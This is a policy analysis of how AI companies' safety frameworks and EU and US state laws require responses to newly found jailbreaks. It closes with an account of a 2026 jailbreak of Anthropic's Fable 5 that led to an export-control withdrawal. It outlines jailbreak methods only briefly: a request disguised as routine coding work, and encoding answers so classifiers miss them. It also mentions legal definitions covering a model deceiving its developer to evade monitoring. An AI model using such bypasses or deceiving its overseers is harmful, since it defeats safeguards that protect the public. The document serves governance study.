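OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the decision among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. According to Stelling and colleagues, leadership can also decide without the advisory group, and the board can reverse a decision. This is close to the arrangement in the table, except that the advisory group can't make a binding finding.

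OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI can deploy a model that reaches High only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it has considerable control over when the halt ends. Stelling and colleagues also point out that the commitment to halt doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use.

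A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to a response plan. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Under the newer document, OpenAI uses threat intelligence, monitoring and expert advice to judge whether a model needs more safeguards. It also has an internal incident plan with procedures for rating a report's severity, alerting the right teams, investigating the cause and fixing it. Reports can come from employees, users, regulators or the press.

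OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. These conditions could serve as triggers if OpenAI attached a required step to each. The published description of the incident process mentions deadlines only for reports to the authorities, not for investigating or repairing a problem.

The two documents also define serious harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. A jailbreak that could plausibly lead to 200 deaths would therefore meet the second definition but not the first.

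#### The promised rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin attributes the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the replacement for its Preparedness Framework yet. Its *Safety* page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November 2026, and none is a new framework, so the April 2025 version is probably still in force. OpenAI has announced new practices separately, though. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

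OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It works through the computers that run the models, so each research project doesn't need its own off switch. With a tool this fast, nearly all of the delay comes from people. If it takes six hours to find someone authorized to give the order, shortening the 35 seconds to 10 would make no practical difference.

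#### Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough. They shared their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. Stelling and colleagues note that the policy left it unclear whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them.

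Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, applied to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Deployment safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that such people could "consistently" get dangerous help, so a single lucky answer wouldn't break the requirement. Anthropic also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted level of risk, and review the system's performance at reasonable intervals.

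Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, is an early public account of a developer preparing for its safeguards to fail. Classifiers checked conversations in real time. To find jailbreaks that got past them, Anthropic used a bug bounty, other classifiers that reviewed past conversations, and threat intelligence partners. When it found a jailbreak, it could generate imitations of it and train a new classifier on them, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. The policy required repairs to be prompt enough to keep a jailbreak from meaningfully helping an attacker, but it didn't specify a number of days.

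Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026. The main change was to when the company would pause development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans and reports about risk.

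The old pledge also had an exception, which said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. Version 3.0 goes further: a competitor's position can now be a reason not to pause at all. Since the pledge was about developing models, the change doesn't settle how quickly Anthropic must repair a model it has already deployed.

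#### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other companies' frameworks are less specific about released models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, the one METR examined in December 2025) says that monitoring after release may lead the company to update its safety cases and safeguards "if deemed necessary", but it doesn't commit the company to testing the safeguards at regular intervals. The table compares the main provisions, using the older version of Anthropic's framework because its wording on this subject is more detailed.

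| Company and framework | Evidence after release | If safeguards fall short | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Uses monitoring, threat intelligence and incident reports | Won't deploy the model; halts development at the Critical level | Leadership, with advice from an internal group and oversight by the board |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | Defines evidence of acceptable risk in advance and reviews performance | Reduces the risk promptly; may pause training; withdraws a model only as a last resort | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
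| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | May update its safeguards | Has conditions for halting development and deployment | Refers to governance bodies without identifying them |
| Meta | Observes models in use to judge whether its safeguards are adequate | Stops development if a critical risk can't be mitigated | A leadership team |
| Microsoft | Re-evaluates models at least every six months | Has conditions for halting development and deployment | Named roles for senior executives |
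| xAI | Observes how people use its models | May temporarily shut a system down | Decision rules remain vague |

The fixed periods in these frameworks mostly set how often companies evaluate their models. Microsoft's is six months, and Naver, a South Korean company, re-evaluates every three months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. None of these periods would make a company respond quickly to the researcher's email, so a company would need a separate rule for that.

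### What Stelling and colleagues measured

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That gave 780 scores, each from 0% (the company doesn't mention the subject) to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more checked them for consistency.

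Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. An imaginary company that copied the best provision from each framework would score 54%. The results that matter most for a response plan were:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking that safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI lead with 43%; six companies score 10% or less |
| Numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate | No company scores above 10% |
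| Finding new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere lead with 50%; nine companies score 10% or less |
| Adding newly found risks to the company's risk models | Meta leads with 75%; ten companies score 10% or less |
| Letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference | All twelve score 0% |

Meta leads on new risks because it says it may add new categories to its assessments and commits to designing tests for new threats. But Stelling and colleagues note that this process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. A jailbreak that unlocked three of an attack's four steps wouldn't meet that condition, although an attacker might manage the fourth without the model's help.

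These scores measure published promises, so a company could score 0% despite having an excellent private response plan, or score well while ignoring its promises. The study also excludes other documents, so Anthropic got no credit for the practical details in its ASL-3 announcement. Meta scores 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

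Publishing a commitment doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it, either. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They reasonably argue that companies ought to publish such commitments, so a low score is a fair criticism of the document, but it isn't evidence that the company's safeguards are weak.

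### Should companies bind themselves?

A firm commitment is most useful when keeping it is inconvenient. If a company has promised to restrict a product within three days of a serious jailbreak, employees can point to the rule and outsiders can check whether the company followed it. A company that says only that it "may consider" a restriction can keep selling the product without breaking any promise. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

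Companies reply that fixed rules go out of date, and OpenAI's experience gives this some support. At the High level, its framework requires safeguards against misuse before external release, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, and no customer was misusing it. A company focused on following rules about customers could have missed this more urgent problem.

Precise rules can also put candid companies at a disadvantage, because critics can hold a company to a published number much more easily than they can hold a competitor to a promise to act "responsibly". The draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber evaluations. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, left them out, though Stelling and colleagues don't establish why.

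The pressure can be stronger inside the company, where staff may avoid a finding that automatically leads to withdrawal. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a counterexample. When OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this a day later, even though the Critical level carries the framework's strictest consequences. This is a single case, from a company under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, but it shows that a company may disclose a bad finding even when a strict rule applies.

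Competition is the hardest objection to answer. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI described this as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company now wants common standards, so that careful developers aren't at a disadvantage. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Companies do sometimes slow down voluntarily, but outsiders can't rely on them to do it again, because nothing obliges them to.

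These objections are much stronger against some commitments than others. Pausing training for six months might give a competitor a lasting lead, but restricting pathogen questions for three weeks would give it little advantage. Technical thresholds may need frequent revision, but it would have made as much sense in 2023 as it does now to require a panel to decide within 14 days and to keep restrictions in place until it does. Companies could therefore commit firmly to deadlines, decision-makers and default steps, and keep more freedom to change the thresholds.

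They can reduce the penalty for candour in the same way. A developer that promises to investigate, restrict and repair within stated times, rather than promising that its safeguards will never fail, can disclose a failure and still keep its promise by fixing it on schedule.

All twelve frameworks that METR examined allow for updates, which is sensible, but a company could use an update to escape a commitment just as it begins to apply. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or weakens a commitment without good reason unless the company publishes a list of changes with reasons. A company should judge each report under the rules in force when the report arrived. Suppose a company's rules deem safeguards insufficient if a jailbreak works on more than 50% of prohibited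 requests, and a reported jailbreak works on 60%. The company may have good reasons to raise the limit to 80% for future cases, but it should still find the safeguards insufficient in this case.

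## What do laws require when new evidence appears?

Laws on advanced AI impose two kinds of duty that matter for a response plan. Incident duties start when harm or some other defined event occurs, and usually require a report by a deadline. Evidence duties start when new information undermines the developer's argument that its system is safe, even if nobody has been harmed. European rules contain both kinds, but American state laws consist mainly of incident duties, so they require little when a researcher privately reports a jailbreak.

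### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the four duties in Article 55 are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

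The details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act. CSET writes that regulators will presume that signatories who follow the Code comply with the Act, but the Code's objectives state that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

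#### When the safety argument stops holding

Before release, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer in the invented case might write that its reasoning would no longer hold if anyone found a universal jailbreak for pathogen questions in under 200 hours.

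Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, the signatory has to update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

- One of the conditions in the report has come true.
- The model's abilities, or the ways people use it, have changed materially.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
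- Other developments suggest that the earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

This is the clearest duty to respond to new evidence in any of these laws. Even news about a competitor's model can trigger it. The developer can't avoid it by listing few conditions in its report, because the general test applies even if none of those conditions has occurred.

For an update, a signatory has to repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse the parts that still apply. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it has to add safeguards and, as necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Because the rule covers risks that will soon be unacceptable, the signatory has to act on a forecast, much as Clymer and colleagues recommend with their grace period.

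The Code is less clear about timing. A developer that changes its own model, for example by connecting it to new tools, has to finish the assessment and the update before it releases the change. If the evidence comes from outside, the developer only has to finish within a "reasonable" time. It could spend four months on the researcher's email and claim that this was reasonable, and the AI Office would have no fixed deadline to cite. Once the developer has confirmed the update, it must give the AI Office access within five business days. Signatories also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

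The Code applies a similar test to the company's whole safety framework. A signatory reviews the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works. The Code gives the example of safeguards that have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. Each update needs a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

#### Monitoring after release

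Signatories have to keep gathering information that could show that a model's risks are unacceptable. The Code suggests eleven methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, and watching public forums and known malware. These are examples, so a signatory could comply without a bug bounty if the rest of its monitoring was adequate. If a signatory uses the model in its own products, it has to monitor the model there too.

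The rules on outside testers are firmer. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one that the developer has already assessed. The signatory may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results, provided they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and not using their findings to threaten anyone.

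The company also can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. Mindgard waited about 34 business days before it published its findings on Moonshot's models, so it would have met this standard. However, the protection covers evaluators to whom the company has given access under published criteria, which probably excludes a stranger who emails a jailbreak.

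#### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's malfunction has to lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* calls on developers to report such incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission and national authorities. The Code gives signatories a deadline for each type of harm:

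| What the model contributed to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that a reasonable suspicion is enough to start it, at least for incidents involving infrastructure. After the first report, the developer sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

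The Code also explains that companies need to prepare before an incident, because by the time they learn that something has gone wrong, they may have lost or overwritten the records that would show how. A developer that deletes conversations after a week might not be able to tell whether anyone used the researcher's text a month earlier.

#### What the Commission can do

The EU's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can from that date request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Under the Act, it can also require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, even if no one has been harmed. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office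 to such risks. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. How well the system works will also depend on staff. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that staff had so many urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow the latest developments in AI.

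### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it aligns some key definitions with California's. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All developers of these models must report incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

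The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
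- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's newer framework uses the same figures for deaths and damage.

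The laws exclude risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions. Under the industry's severity scales, by contrast, help from other AI models can reduce a jailbreak's capability gain to zero.

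| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one did |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
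| Who receives the urgent report | An appropriate authority, such as the police | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In New York, smaller companies have the same duty to report as large developers, but the clause that sets fines for failing to report applies only to large developers.

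The 24-hour rule also has a gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, and every listed incident except the deception item requires harm. Suppose a developer's staff discover that a user with a jailbreak is about to release a pathogen. On a literal reading, no incident has occurred yet, so neither state law requires them to warn anyone. They would presumably call the police anyway, but a law meant to prevent deaths should require a warning.

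#### State duties that don't wait for harm

Large developers in both states must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it responds to critical incidents, and what criteria it uses to decide when to update the framework. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

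New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to begin an additional assessment within three days of a serious report, that promise becomes legally enforceable. But neither law requires the promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Suppose a company honestly writes in its March release report that its pathogen safeguards are very hard to bypass, but the researcher's email disproves this in April. Repeating the claim in May would risk breaking the law. The laws don't make clear whether the company also has to correct the old report on its website.

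A large correction could require a new public report. Developers have to publish one, with a summary of their risk assessments, before or when they release a "substantially modified" version of a model. Retraining the model might count as a substantial modification, but blocking one piece of text surely doesn't. A new classifier is a less clear case, because it changes the product but not the model. Each large developer's framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

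In California, employees can also bring evidence to the authorities. SB 53 protects certain staff who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer who thought the company was ignoring a dangerous jailbreak could use either route, but the law doesn't require the engineer to report it.

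### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The usual report goes to both a state agency and the attorney general.

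Illinois differs most from the other two states in requiring audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must get an independent audit of their models' risks and safeguards every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and give the full report to the state agency or the attorney general on request. Skadden adds that the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

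An audit can uncover a problem before it has hurt anyone, so it comes closer to an evidence duty than anything in the other two states' laws. But audits are annual, so if the researcher's email arrives a week after one, the next auditor may not see it for almost a year. The audit is better suited to checking whether a developer handled the past year's reports properly, especially if the auditor can compare the log of incoming reports with what the company did about each one.

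Federal rules could eventually replace some of these state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process by which Illinois recognises federal requirements, including those on audits, that are equivalent to or stricter than its own. California and New York have similar provisions for incident reports.

### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with several security agencies. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them, and helps decide which to repair first and how to distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

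The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. A flaw that an AI model finds in a bank's software clearly belongs in the clearinghouse, but the order leaves open whether the clearinghouse should also accept weaknesses in a chatbot's own safeguards, such as a prompt that makes it discuss pathogens.

Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order encourages this but doesn't require it. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for AI models. Its firm instructions apply to government agencies, and none requires a developer to report a problem. The federal government does have other powers,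 such as the export controls it placed on Claude Fable 5.

### One private jailbreak under every law

Suppose it is February 2028, when the three state laws and the Illinois audit duty will all apply. A large developer that has signed the EU Code receives the researcher's text and confirms it is a universal jailbreak for questions about pathogens. The researcher has told no one else, and the developer finds no sign of misuse.

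| Law | Does the developer have to report the jailbreak? | To whom and by when |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Not as a serious incident, but it has to update the Model Report if the jailbreak materially undermines the safety justification | The AI Office, within five business days of confirming an update that it finishes in a "reasonable" time |
| EU AI Act, for a company that hasn't signed the Code | Probably not, though it still has to assess and reduce the risk | No fixed deadline |
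| SB 53 in California | Almost certainly not | None |
| RAISE Act in New York | Almost certainly not | None |
| SB 315 in Illinois | Probably not, though the next auditor may examine it | The agency or attorney general can request the audit report |
| June 2026 executive order | No | The developer may offer it to the clearinghouse |

The European requirement depends on the meaning of "materially undermined". In this case, that depends mainly on how long the researcher took to find the text, compared with the 200 hours in the developer's argument. The developer makes this judgment first, which is a good reason to put a number in the Model Report before release.

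It is also unclear whether the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies. Recital 115 includes "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats that a developer's cybersecurity should consider, so a universal jailbreak could arguably count as such a breach. But the Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, and the researcher's test caused none, so the argument that no incident report is due seems stronger.

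In the American laws, the item that may or may not apply is deception by a model. Some jailbreaks make a model encode its answer so that a classifier won't recognise it, which might count as using "deceptive techniques" against the developer. The laws don't specify whether the model has to do this on its own initiative. The item excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour, and the researcher was running something close to one. The question would be harder if a criminal used the same technique.

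Now suppose someone else finds the jailbreak, and on 1 June the developer learns that an attack carried out with expert help from the model has killed 60 people. New York and Illinois require a report by 4 June, the EU Code by 11 June and California by 16 June. If the attackers may strike again soon, the three states require the developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

If the attack killed three people, the EU deadline would stay the same, because one death is enough. The position in California and New York would be less certain, because their definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer could argue that three deaths don't meet the definition. A prosecutor could reply that the dangerous event happened and that luck kept the toll low. A developer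 would be wise to report without waiting for a court to decide.

### Do reporting duties encourage developers to look?

A duty to report incidents may discourage a developer from looking for them. Suppose a thorough search of old conversations would cost $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a reportable incident, which would cost the company $20 million in lost business. The search then has an expected cost of $3 million (1 + 0.1 × 20). Unless the company expects to save more than that by catching the problem early, it is cheaper not to search. A fine for failing to report doesn't change this if the law applies only to incidents the company knows about.

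California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, which may tempt a company to leave its investigation unfinished. New York's 72-hour deadline can also start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so it can't delay the deadline just by avoiding a formal conclusion. Neither rule requires a company to gather the facts, but the EU Code does by requiring it to monitor models after release.

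American product safety law goes further on both points. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer has to report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even before anyone is injured. The regulator also treats a company as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with reasonable care. A similar rule for AI would cover the researcher's jailbreak even if the developer left the email unread. It would need a severity threshold, or regulators could receive hundreds of reports of trivial jailbreaks for every serious one.

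Aviation shows that the treatment of people who report safety problems matters. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's. The US aviation regulator set up a national reporting programme in 1975, and a year later gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The programme now receives about 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will report near misses in large numbers when it is safe to do so, though it doesn't prove that the programme prevents crashes.

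In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and told neither the public nor the regulator, which was already investigating an earlier breach. A court later convicted the company's security chief of obstructing that investigation. An AI company could similarly hide an incident by paying someone who had misused a jailbreak and recording the payment as a reward for research.

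The AI laws give developers who report incidents some of the protections that pilots have. Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public records requests, and the EU Code's signatories recognise that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. But the reports go to authorities that can act against the developer or pass them to others who can, so developers have less protection than pilots. A separate, confidential channel for jailbreaks that have caused no harm would come closer to the aviation model, particularly if a body without enforcement powers ran it.

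Nobody yet knows how AI developers will respond to these incentives. California's emergency office must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027, and New York's new office will do the same from 2028. A low count could mean there were few incidents or that companies weren't looking for them. The summaries would be easier to interpret if developers also disclosed how many reports they had received and investigated.

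## What happened when researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Anthropic received a report that a team at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. Before anyone had published a test of how dangerous the method was, the US government restricted access to the model and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The government and Anthropic then spent about two weeks assessing the danger, which a response plan would normally put first.

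### From release to withdrawal in three days

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. In its launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

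Anthropic had prepared for jailbreaks. It says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and aimed to make universal ones very expensive to produce. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

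A first claim of success came within days. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a researcher publicly claimed to have broken the model's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration didn't get past its classifiers.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers used a request that resembled routine coding work to get the model to identify security flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all advanced models, including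 those of other companies.

These details come from unnamed people familiar with Amazon, which hasn't confirmed the conversations. In Insider.gr's *Amazon*, a Greek version of a Reuters report, a spokesperson says only that governments sometimes ask Amazon about possible security risks.

On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes. The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the models. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a threat to national security. Both accounts could be true. Ninety minutes may be enough to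 block one piece of text, but not to retrain and test a classifier, and a company that thought the bypass was harmless might well have refused to withdraw its main product.

The order was an export control that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

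A list of verified customers prepared in advance would have helped less here than in most emergencies, because even an American hospital employs foreign nationals. Anthropic would have had to verify every person who used the hospital's account.

### The government's reasons

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order but didn't publish it. Just Security, a legal and policy publication, noted at the time that the government hadn't released the reason or legal basis for it either. The text became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg obtained it. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, quotes the licence requirement as applying "until further notice" and says a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment. The letter warned of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

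Lutnick cited a rule covering exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specifics, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

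The government still had reasons to worry. Anthropic had repeatedly described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. It considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, someone who removed them all would have access to those abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government was concerned because it believed the jailbreak gave Fable "Mythos-level capabilities". A cyberattack can also do its damage within hours, so officials couldn't count on having much time to respond.

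The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also says that the risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported abilities. But it calls a licence requirement covering every foreign person in every country unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that giving customers remote access to software doesn't count as exporting it. The Harvard essay similarly argues that a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

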